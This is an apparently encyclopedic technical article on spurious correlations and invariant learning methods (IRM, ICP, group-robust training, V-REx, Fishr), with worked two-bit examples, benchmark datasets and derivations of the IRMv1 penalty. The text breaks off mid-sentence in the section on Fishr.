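# Invariant learning and sample reweighting against spurious correlations

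## Spurious correlations, environments and groups

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label to be predicted that holds in the training data but weakens, disappears or reverses elsewhere. A model that relies on such a link can pass all its developers' tests and still fail on data from a new place. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens in scans from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. Invariant learning and sample reweighting are two families of training methods that aim to prevent this. Invariant methods compare data from several sources and penalise a predictor whose best use of a feature differs between them. Reweighting methods change how much individual examples or kinds of example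 count in training.

The usual example is a hypothetical network in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) that has to tell pictures of cows from pictures of camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on green pasture, and most of the camels stand in deserts. After training, the network fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach because it has learned a simple rule that labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

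A model that relies on the background has not failed by the standard of ordinary training, which is the average loss. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how far the prediction of a model f for an input x is from the true label y. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the smallest average loss over all n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). This formula has no term for why a feature predicts the label. If the background carries any information that the animal's shape does not already give, a predictor that uses both has a lower average loss than one that uses shape alone. Exceptions to the background rule also have little effect. If cows on sand make up 1% of the pictures, getting every one of them wrong lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

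Developers normally check a model on a test set, which is data kept out of training. They also normally shuffle the data before dividing it, so the test set contains the same proportion of cows on grass as the training set, and the background rule does equally well on both. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original handwriting came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed it so that the training and test sets would contain similar writers. Shuffling like this makes the two sets more alike, but it also discards the record of how the data change from source to source, which one would need to tell a stable correlation from a spurious one.

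### Two ways of dividing the data

Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping data from different sources separate. An *environment* is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one country or one year. A *stable feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment considered, so a feature that is stable across the hospitals of one country may not be stable across the world. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes in other environments. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. Pasture predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, which shows that it is spurious. The aim is to find a predictor f with a low value of max R_e(f), where R_e(f) is its expected loss in environment e and the maximum is over all relevant environments,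 including those absent from the training data.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides the data differently. It starts from a known spurious feature and defines a *group* as the examples that share a label and a value of that feature. Two animals and two backgrounds make four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Cows usually appear on grass and camels on sand, so those are the majority groups and the other two are the minority groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the test accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. A model that used only the background would have a worst-group accuracy of zero, even if its average accuracy were high.

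The two divisions need different labels. An environment label records where an example came from. It is often already available, for example when the hospital's name is in the file, and nobody has to guess which feature is spurious. But environment labels are useless if the correlation is equally strong in every source. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random subsets of one large dataset follow the same distribution and so provide no diversity. A group label requires someone to have suspected the background and recorded it for each training picture. This takes much more work, but it identifies each exception to the correlation, and a single source of data is enough.

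The two approaches also have different goals. Sagawa and colleagues seek a low loss on the worst group in the training data, and hence on any mixture of those groups. Arjovsky and colleagues hope for a low loss in environments that nobody has sampled yet, which is more ambitious and harder to guarantee.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word "spurious" for features that the label itself causes, and speak of "invariant" and "environmental" features instead. If a disease causes a symptom, for example, the correlation between them reflects a real causal link, even if the symptom is common among one hospital's patients and rare among another's. Ye and colleagues use "spurious" more broadly, for correlations that tend to change when the data distribution shifts. The broader sense is more useful for prediction, because a model that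 relies on an unstable symptom fails on new patients in much the same way as one that relies on a metal token.

### A two-bit example

The smallest version of the problem has only two binary inputs. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, let the label Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input X1 is a copy of Y that has the wrong sign 25% of the time, in every environment. The input X2 is also a noisy copy of Y, but its error rate depends on the environment: 10% in one training environment and 20% in the other. X1 plays the part of the animal's shape and X2 that of the background. (Both are effects of the label, so Rosenfeld and colleagues would call X2 environmental.)

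ERM pools the two environments in equal parts, and in the pooled data X2 disagrees with Y 15% of the time. With squared loss, the best prediction for a given pair of inputs is the average of Y over the examples with that pair. Both inputs are +1 with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 when the label is positive and 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 when it is negative. Positive labels therefore account for 94.4% of these examples, and the average of Y is 0.944 − 0.056 = 0.889. For X1 = +1 and X2 = −1, the two probabilities are 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 and 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, so 34.6% of the labels are positive and the average is −0.308. Flipping both inputs reverses the sign of the average, which gives the other two cases.

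In all four cases the prediction has the same sign as X2, and the stable bit affects only the predictor's confidence. This is sensible on the training data, where following X2 gives a 15% error rate, compared with 25% for following X1.

Kamath and colleagues then consider an environment in which X2 disagrees with the label 90% of the time. The table shows the consequences, using their definition of the loss as half the squared error. A positive value in the fourth column means the prediction has the correct sign.

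| Case | Share of pooled training data | Share when X2 is wrong 90% of the time | Prediction × label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits agree with Y | 63.75% | 7.5% | 0.889 | 0.006 |
| Only X1 agrees | 11.25% | 67.5% | −0.308 | 0.855 |
| Only X2 agrees | 21.25% | 2.5% | 0.308 | 0.240 |
| Neither agrees | 3.75% | 22.5% | −0.889 | 1.784 |

The predictor is the same in both environments and only the shares change. The average loss rises from 0.218 to 0.985, and 90% of the predictions have the wrong sign. A model that always output zero would do better, with a loss of 0.5. Invariant methods seek a predictor that uses X1 alone, which would have a loss of 0.375 in every environment. The calculation assumes unlimited samples and allows any function of the two bits, so neither more examples from the same two environments nor a more flexible model would help.

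In the pooled data, the two majority groups (where X2 equals Y) each hold 42.5% of the examples and the two minority groups each hold 7.5%. ERM's predictor classifies every majority example correctly and every minority example wrongly, so its average accuracy is 85% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. Within each group, X1 equals Y 75% of the time in every environment. The environments therefore differ only in their share of minority examples, which is 10% and 20% in training and 90% in the reversed case, so a predictor with a low loss on every group would also have a low loss in every environment. Real environments, such as two hospitals, usually differ in more than the strength of one correlation.

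For the same kind of two-bit problem, Li (2026) proves in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* that ERM, in the form of logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, follows the spurious bit as soon as its average training correlation with the label exceeds that of the stable bit. Each bit's correlation with the label is one minus twice its error rate. In training, this is 0.5 for the stable bit X1 and 0.7 on average for the spurious bit X2, so the condition is met here.

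A model can use a spurious feature without failing. The learned rule does worse than the stable rule only if the spurious bit's correlation at test time falls below 0.5, and the extra error rate is half the difference. In the reversed environment the correlation is −0.8, so the extra error is (0.5 + 0.8)/2, or 65 percentage points, which is the gap between error rates of 90% and 25%. In a new environment where X2 erred 15% of the time, the same predictor would be more accurate than one based on X1. Li also shows that if the stable bit had no noise, the trained model would still put some weight on the spurious bit but would misclassify nothing.

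### Four standard datasets

Much of the experimental work on these methods uses a handful of datasets. Arjovsky and colleagues designed one of them, *Colored MNIST*, as an image version of the two-bit problem. They gave each handwritten digit a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and flipped that label with probability 0.25. They then coloured the digit red or green to match the final label, but flipped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. The shape of the digit corresponds to X1 and the colour to X2. The 25% label noise is important because without it the shape would be the better predictor and ERM would be less likely to use the colour.

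Sagawa and colleagues prepared three further datasets with group labels.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word present or absent | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) |

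To make *Waterbirds*, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs sorted by species and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. They put 95% of the waterbirds in the training set on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the validation set (the data for choosing settings) and the test set, they split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, because there would otherwise be too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. They calculate average accuracy by weighting each group's result by its share of the training set. They acknowledge that a balanced validation set is a luxury, and that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed one.

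The correlations in the other two datasets already existed before anyone studied them. *CelebA* is a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the men are blond. In *MultiNLI*, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers produced the data, and words such as "never" and "nothing" are disproportionately common in the contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues treat the presence of any of four such words as the spurious feature, which gives six groups when combined with the three labels. They also re-split the data into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test to have enough rare examples for evaluation. In all three datasets, the smallest group makes up about 1% of the training examples, so even complete failure on it would barely lower average accuracy.

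### Why networks favour simple features

In the two-bit problem, ERM relies on X2 because X2 is the better predictor. This does not fully explain the cows and camels, where the network uses the landscape even though the animal's shape predicts the label at least as well. Many researchers attribute this to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple functions when more complex ones would also fit the data.

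Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made the idea precise by measuring a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. They then built images in which two features of unequal simplicity each determine the label on their own. Images in one class have a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and images in the other have a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Replacing the photographs with random ones from the same dataset left the trained networks' performance unchanged, but doing the same to the digits reduced it to chance. On synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones, so the bias can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data.

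*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies this result. It analyzes the leading components of what the networks learn on the same images and finds that the networks do generally pick up the photographs. The two findings are compatible because Shah and colleagues tested which features determine a network's output, not which features it represents internally. The difference matters in practice because a feature that a network has learned but does not use may be easier to recover than one it never learned.

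*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves part of the mechanism in a simple case, using a small two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two input bits differ, a rule that no straight boundary can express, while a third bit agrees with the label in most examples (the majority group). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, learns the third bit first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies the majority examples with a large enough margin, they contribute little to further weight updates, and the true rule remains suppressed. As the number of input bits grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and to zero on the minority group, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the true rule if the third bit carried no information.

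The theorem assumes that the minority share shrinks towards zero as the inputs grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, when the share stays constant, the network does eventually learn the true rule but also keeps the spurious bit.

The bias is not always harmful, and its strength depends on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at a more even pace, on digits with one added spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

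The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The length of this description is the number of bits needed to describe a predictor, which is fixed, plus the number needed to encode its errors, which grows in proportion to the number of examples. A crude rule based on colour therefore gives the shortest description of a small dataset, but a more complex and accurate rule based on shape gives a shorter one once the dataset is large enough. In tests on a variant of Colored MNIST, the dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes predicted by the theory.

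The same experiments show that more data does not cure the problem. Marty and colleagues also added watermarks, drawn from a different set of patterns in each environment, which were hard to learn but predicted the label better than the digit did. The networks relied on the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but with more data they relied on the watermarks instead. Extra data from the same sources favours whichever feature predicts best in those sources, which is X2 in the two-bit problem.

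## How invariant risk minimisation works

The idea behind invariant risk minimisation (IRM) comes from a statistical method for finding causes. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from a known property of causal models. The distribution of a variable Y given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes only on parts of the system other than Y. If a direct cause is left out or an effect of Y is included, this distribution may change between environments.

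### Invariant causal prediction

Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), uses this property in reverse. It looks for sets of variables that have a stable relation to Y and treats them as candidates for the causes. In its main form it assumes a linear model, Y = μ + Xγ + ε, with the same coefficients γ and the same distribution of the noise ε in every environment. Only the variables in some unknown set S* have non-zero coefficients. The search has three steps:

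1. For every subset of the input variables, regress Y on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the residuals (the part of Y that the regression leaves unexplained) are the same in every environment.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Return only the variables that appear in all the surviving subsets.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied much more in the experiments with knockouts than in those without, so the empty set of predictors fails the test. Once they condition on the activity of a second gene, the difference is no longer significant, so the set containing only that second gene passes.

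The last step makes the method cautious. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the set S* is accepted with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever S* is accepted, it contains every variable common to all accepted subsets. The chance that ICP returns a false cause is therefore at most 5%, however many subsets there are. However, ICP may return very few causes, or none. With a single environment, the empty set is always accepted, so the output is empty.

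This would also happen in the two-bit example. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability in both training environments, so the empty set passes and ICP returns nothing. That is reasonable for a method meant to avoid false claims about causes. For prediction, a better choice would be the most informative invariant set, which here contains only X1.

ICP is also a poor fit for images. The number of subsets doubles with each added variable, and a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10²³⁶. Unlimited computing power would not solve the problem, because the same pixel shows part of a cow in one picture and grass in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels corresponds to the animal. Arjovsky and colleagues write that causal relations hold between the objects in a scene, so a method for images has to construct variables that describe those objects before it can test those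 variables for invariance.

### A regression on a cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate their own method with a regression problem in which one input causes the target and the other is an effect of it:

- X1 is Gaussian noise with variance σ².
- Y is X1 plus further Gaussian noise with variance σ².
- X2 is Y plus Gaussian noise with variance 1.

The value of σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from X1 alone has a coefficient of 1 in both. Y equals X1 plus noise, so the best prediction from both inputs adds an estimate of that noise to X1. The difference X2 − X1 equals the noise plus an error of variance 1, so the best estimate of the noise is a(X2 − X1), with a = σ²/(σ² + 1). The prediction is then (1 − a)X1 + aX2.

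| Inputs | Coefficients when σ² = 10 | Coefficients when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | 20/21 | 40/41 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |

Only the regression on the cause, X1, is the same in both environments, but it is much less accurate on the training data. When σ² is 10, its mean squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the regression on both inputs. Ordinary training therefore puts nearly all the weight on X2. If an intervention in a new environment set X2 to a million, the ordinarily trained predictor would be wrong by roughly a million, while the regression on X1 would be as accurate as before.

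Several existing methods fail on this problem. ICP rejects the regression on X1 because the variance of its residuals doubles from one environment to the other. Domain adaptation methods, which look for features with the same distribution in every environment, would discard X1 because its own variance changes. Minimising the error of the worst training environment also fails. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors, and any such average favours X2 here.

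### The optimisation problem

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "classifier" for regression as well.) They call the combined predictor *invariant* if the same w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment. IRM looks for the most accurate predictor of this kind:

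minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

Here R_e is the expected loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The sum is the ordinary training objective, and the constraint excludes any representation Φ for which no single w is optimal in every environment.

For each value of the features, the best classifier outputs the average label under squared loss and the label probabilities under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In both cases the constraint means that E[Y | Φ(X) = h] must be the same in all environments, for every feature value h that occurs in them. Only the average has to match, so IRM accepts the regression on X1 that ICP rejects. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, restates the condition for cross-entropy as conditional independence, meaning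 that once the features are known, the environment carries no further information about the label.

This is easy to check in the two-bit example, where X1 is the stable bit and X2 the spurious one.

| What the representation keeps | Average label, X2 wrong 10% of the time | Average label, X2 wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| X1, when it is +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X2, when it is +1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
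| Both bits, when both are +1 | 0.929 | 0.846 |

Keeping neither bit satisfies the constraint, but the prediction is then always zero, with a loss of 0.5. Keeping X1 also satisfies it and gives the prediction 0.5 × X1, with a loss of 0.375. Kamath and colleagues report that these are the only two invariant predictors across all environments that differ only in the error rate of X2. IRM selects the one with the lower loss, so it recovers X1, the stable bit.

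### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The problem is hard to solve as stated because every constraint contains its own optimisation. Each change to Φ would require finding the best classifier for each environment again. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a simpler problem, IRMv1, which works with standard gradient-based training.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first turns the constraint into a penalty. The objective becomes Σ [R_e(w ∘ Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e)], where D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and the penalty weight λ sets the balance between accuracy and invariance.

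An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier. In the regression example, let the representation consist of X1 and c × X2, and let w use only the first feature. Setting c to zero removes the spurious input. When σ² is 10, the squared distance is 0.83 × (1 + 1/c²) for any non-zero c. This is about 83 at c = 0.1 and about 8,300 at c = 0.01, but it drops to zero at c = 0. The distance grows as c shrinks because the best classifier's weight on the second feature increases to offset the smaller c. Gradient descent on this penalty would therefore increase c, moving it away from the correct value of zero.

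For linear regression, the best classifier solves the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. Computing it requires a matrix inversion, which produces the large numbers. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the inversion by using the squared difference between the two sides as the penalty. In the same example, this penalty equals 100c², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0.

Dividing all features by 1,000 and multiplying the classifier by 1,000 makes the penalty a million times smaller without changing any prediction. To prevent this, Arjovsky and colleagues fix the classifier in advance and train only the representation Φ. This loses no generality because Φ can absorb any rescaling.

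The fixed classifier can even be the single number 1.0. For linear predictors with convex losses, they prove that a coefficient vector v is invariant exactly when v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment. In other words, making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in any of them. Φ is now the whole predictor, and w is a dummy multiplier that serves only to measure this effect. The final objective is:

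minimise Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖²] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.0.

The gradient measures how the loss in environment e changes when the predictions are scaled slightly. If a network relies on a cue that is stronger in one hospital than in another, its predictions will typically be underconfident in the first and overconfident in the second, which makes both gradients non-zero.

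Training estimates the gradient from small random batches of data. Squaring a noisy estimate would make the penalty too large on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the gradients from two independent batches of the same environment.

IRMv1 is easier to optimise than the original problem but still not convex. With squared loss, the condition for each environment describes an ellipsoid in the space of coefficients. These ellipsoids can intersect in several separate pieces, one of which contains the useless predictor that always outputs zero, so the result can depend on where training starts.

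The penalty is also weaker than the original constraint, because it tests only whether a change of scale would help. Predictors that are not truly invariant can therefore pass the test, and in some problems IRMv1 selects one of them. In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) explains why a stricter penalty is difficult. With the usual losses, a zero gradient means that a linear classifier is optimal, but a non-linear classifier may only be at a saddle point. He describes designing a penalty for the non-linear case as an open problem.

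### The penalty in the two-bit example

The two-bit example shows how strong the penalty has to be. As before, the loss is half the squared error, so its gradient at w = 1.0 for a predictor f is E[f²] − E[fY].

For the invariant predictor, 0.5 × X1, both terms are 0.25 in each environment, so the gradient and the penalty are zero. The ERM predictor outputs ±0.889 when the two bits agree and ±0.308, with the sign of X2, when they disagree.

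| Environment | E[f²] | E[fY] | Gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 wrong 10% of the time | 0.5815 | 0.6239 | −0.0424 | 0.167 |
| X2 wrong 20% of the time | 0.5467 | 0.5043 | +0.0424 | 0.269 |

The ERM predictor is too cautious where X2 is more reliable, and multiplying its outputs by 1.07 would reduce the loss there. It is too confident where X2 is less reliable, and the best multiplier there is 0.92. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training corrects neither error.

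These mismatches are small, and squaring makes them smaller, so the two squared gradients sum to only about 0.0036. The invariant predictor's summed loss is 0.750 and the ERM predictor's is 0.436, a difference of 0.314. The invariant predictor therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ exceeds 0.314/0.0036, or about 87. With λ = 1 or 10, which might seem a natural starting point, the penalty would have little effect.

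The figure of 87 comes from comparing only two predictors, and a compromise between them can achieve a lower objective than either. One such predictor outputs ±0.86 when the bits agree and ±0.12 when they disagree, always with the sign of X1. At λ = 87 its objective is about 0.56, against 0.75 for each of the other two. A moderate penalty can thus correct the classifications, giving 75% accuracy in every environment, while the predictor's confidence still depends on X2. In the reversed environment its loss is 0.67, which is worse than the 0.5 for always predicting zero. As λ grows further, the best solution approaches 0.5 × X1. Other predictors also have zero penalty, such as one that outputs 0.6 when X1 is +1 and −0.2 when X1 is −1, but Kamath and colleagues find that 0.5 × X1 has the lowest loss among them.

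The original experiments on Colored MNIST, the image version of this problem, used a far larger weight. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reports a weight of 91,257, with the penalty applied only after the first 190 of about 500 training steps. At that weight, the ERM predictor's small penalty in the two-bit example would become about 329, roughly a thousand times its advantage in loss. The two weights are not directly comparable, since the image experiments used cross-entropy and a neural network, and the original code rescaled the loss to keep the gradients from exploding. In practice, the network first learned from the training labels without the penalty, and the penalty then dominated the rest of training.

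### Causes and the number of environments

A predictor that is invariant across the training environments is useful only if it stays invariant in new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues relate this requirement to causation by considering every environment that an intervention could produce without changing the average of Y given its direct causes, while allowing the noise in Y to vary within a finite range. Across all these environments, a predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y, and this predictor also has the lowest worst-case error.

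The equivalence depends on the size of the set. As Arjovsky points out in the thesis, if only some of these interventions can occur, the causal predictor may be one of many invariant predictors. In the two-bit example, for instance, X1 is an effect of the label, like X2, and a predictor based on X1 is invariant only because its error rate is the same in every environment. An environment in which X1 was wrong 40% of the time would break that invariance. IRM finds whatever is stable across the environments it is given, and the result can be interpreted causally only if those environments vary everything except the mechanism that produces Y.

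For images, the direction of causation is unclear. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this in a closing dialogue between two fictional students. One argues that a human annotator looks at the pixels and then writes the label, so the image causes the label and the relation between them should be fairly stable. In that case, ordinary training may do well. If the label instead comes from a biopsy and the input is an X-ray, the disease causes both, and their relation is more likely to change between hospitals.

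The paper's main guarantee, Theorem 9, does not use causal graphs. It assumes that Y is a linear function of some hidden stable variables plus noise that is independent of them. The observed inputs are a linear mixture of these stable variables and others that may be correlated with anything, including the noise, and the stable variables must be recoverable from the mixture. Let d be the number of observed inputs and r the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent directions it keeps. If there are more than d − r + d/r training environments, and they differ from one another in enough ways, then a linear representation that gives an invariant predictor in training also gives one in all other environments.

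The environments must differ enough, a condition that Arjovsky and colleagues call *linear general position*. Almost any choice of input covariances satisfies it if there are enough environments, but the number required can be large. With 20 inputs, a representation of rank 10 needs more than 12 environments and one of rank 1 needs more than 39. A representation that discards more of the input needs more environments because it can be invariant by accident in more ways.

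The thesis extends the argument to non-linear models. If the class of functions has q parameters and the features have p dimensions, about q/p environments should be enough. For a network with a million parameters and 100 features, that means 10,000 environments. The non-linear version is also less well supported, because it assumes a form of general position that Arjovsky could fully justify only in the linear case.

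### The original experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 with far fewer environments than the theorem requires. Their first experiment extended the regression on a cause and an effect by giving each of the two inputs ten dimensions. They created eight versions of the problem by combining three choices: whether a rotation mixes the inputs, whether a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the target, and whether the noise that differs between environments is in Y or in X2. They trained on three environments and also used one of them to choose λ.

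They then compared each method's estimated coefficients with the true ones. In all eight versions, IRM estimated the weights on the causes most accurately and kept those on the effects closest to zero. In most versions, its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary training. As its design would suggest, ICP rejected most variables, which kept its weights on the effects small but left large errors in its weights on the causes.

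For a representation that keeps all ten causal dimensions, the theorem would require more than 12 environments, so it does not cover this case, in which three were enough. The versions with a hidden variable also violate its assumption that the noise is independent of the stable variables. However, the data in all eight versions came from linear equations with a stable relation built in, and real data may not be linear or contain such a relation.

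The second experiment was Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label well in training but is misleading in the test environment. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over ten runs.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
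| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

A rule based on colour alone would score 85% in training and 10% in the test environment, so the ERM network was mostly relying on colour. IRM's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test environment. The greyscale network, trained without the colours, shows how close ordinary training on the digits can get to 75%. IRM came within about six points of that network's test accuracy.

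IRM did not completely remove the influence of colour. Its accuracy was about four points lower in the test environment than in training, while the greyscale network's accuracy barely changed. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for the three environments were closer together with IRM than with ERM, but they separated at extreme values. The researchers suspect that there are too few examples with such values to estimate the small differences between environments reliably.

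The 66.9% is harder to interpret because of how the settings were chosen. According to *DivIL* (2025), which reused the original configuration, the weight of 91,257 came from a random search over 50 trials. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) notes that the original work tuned its settings on validation data from the test environment, where the relation between colour and label is reversed. Someone facing a new environment would have no such data. Validation data from the training environments would favour ERM, which scores about 17 points higher there. The experiment therefore shows that IRMv1 can suppress colour when λ is right, but not how to find that value from the training environments alone. Lopez-Paz, one of the original paper's four authors, now describes the evidence that IRM improves on ordinary training as limited.

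## Where the invariance penalty fails, and the proposed repairs

The IRMv1 penalty tests only whether rescaling the predictions would lower the loss, so a predictor can pass the test in every environment and still depend on a spurious feature. Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor by changing the error rates in the two-bit problem.

They reduced the error rate of the stable bit X1 from 25% to 10% and set the spurious bit X2's error rate to 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other. X1 is now the better predictor in both, which should make the problem easier. They compared ERM and full IRM, which allows any classifier on top of the representation, with a variant called scalar IRM here. Scalar IRM minimises the training loss among predictors whose IRMv1 penalty is exactly zero, which is the limit of IRMv1 as its penalty weight λ goes to infinity.

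| | ERM | Full IRM | Scalar IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when X1 = +1 and X2 = +1 | 0.938 | 0.8 | 0.956 |
| Prediction when X1 = +1 and X2 = −1 | 0.446 | 0.8 | 0.294 |
| Loss when X2 is wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss when X2 is wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss when X2 is wrong 90% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Scalar IRM depends on X2 even more than ERM does, and its loss in the reversed environment is twice that of full IRM.

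The predictor passes the test because two errors cancel. When both bits are +1, the average label is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second, so the prediction of 0.956 is too high. When X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, the averages are 0.385 and 0.5, so the prediction of 0.294 is too low. Scaling all the predictions down would reduce the first error but increase the second, and the two effects balance exactly in both environments. A classifier that could adjust the two predictions separately would lower the loss, so full IRM rejects this predictor.

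Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, worked out when such predictors exist. Let f = w₁X1 + w₂X2, and let a and b be the correlations of X1 and X2 with the label. The penalty is zero in an environment when

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

Only b differs between the environments. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂, so either w₂ is zero or w₁ = 1/(2a). In the second case, w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)), which is real only if a² exceeds 1/2. For a useful stable bit, the error rate must therefore be below 14.6%. The original two-bit example has a = 0.5, so it has no such solutions. IRMv1 works there, and in the idealised form of Colored MNIST, partly because the stable feature is so noisy.

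More environments would not help, because the extra solutions do not depend on b and so have zero penalty however often X2 is wrong. The mixed predictor in the table also has a lower loss than 0.8 × X1 in any environment where X2 errs less than about 28% of the time, so scalar IRM selects it whenever all the training environments meet that condition. A larger λ makes things worse, because it moves the solution away from ERM and towards scalar IRM.

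However, this failure harms only the model's confidence. All three predictors have the same sign as X1, so they are 90% accurate in every environment, including the reversed one. Kamath and colleagues also looked for the failure in neural networks trained on Colored MNIST, using 100 runs with random settings. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM with the original error rates, but about the same loss with the new ones, where in theory it should have done worse. The predicted gap was easier to see in a network that processed the digit and the colour separately, especially when colour was the stable feature.

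### Penalties on losses, gradients and label correlations

One repair is to compare the losses themselves. Krueger and colleagues proposed V-REx (variance risk extrapolation), which Rosenfeld and colleagues write as

minimise (1/E) Σ R_e(f) + λ Var_e(R_e(f)),

where E is the number of training environments and the variance is taken over their losses. In the altered two-bit problem, the mixed predictor has losses of 0.151 and 0.167, while 0.8 × X1 has a loss of 0.18 in both environments. A large enough λ therefore favours the stable predictor. V-REx still needs a large weight, though. In the original two-bit example, λ must exceed about 60 before 0.5 × X1 has a lower objective than the ERM predictor, compared with 87 for IRMv1.

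Equal losses are also a different condition from invariance, as the earlier regression on a cause and an effect shows. Predicting Y from its cause, X1, gives squared errors of 10 and 20 in the two environments, and V-REx penalises the difference. Using the effect, X2, as the prediction gives an error of 1 in both, so V-REx does not penalise this spurious predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues trace this to an extra assumption in V-REx, that the variance of the label given the features is the same in every environment. IRM requires only the average to be the same.

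Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, compare gradients instead. For each training example i in environment e, they compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to the network's weights. They then calculate the variance of each component of this gradient within the environment, which gives a vector v_e. The penalty is the average squared distance of these vectors from their mean v:

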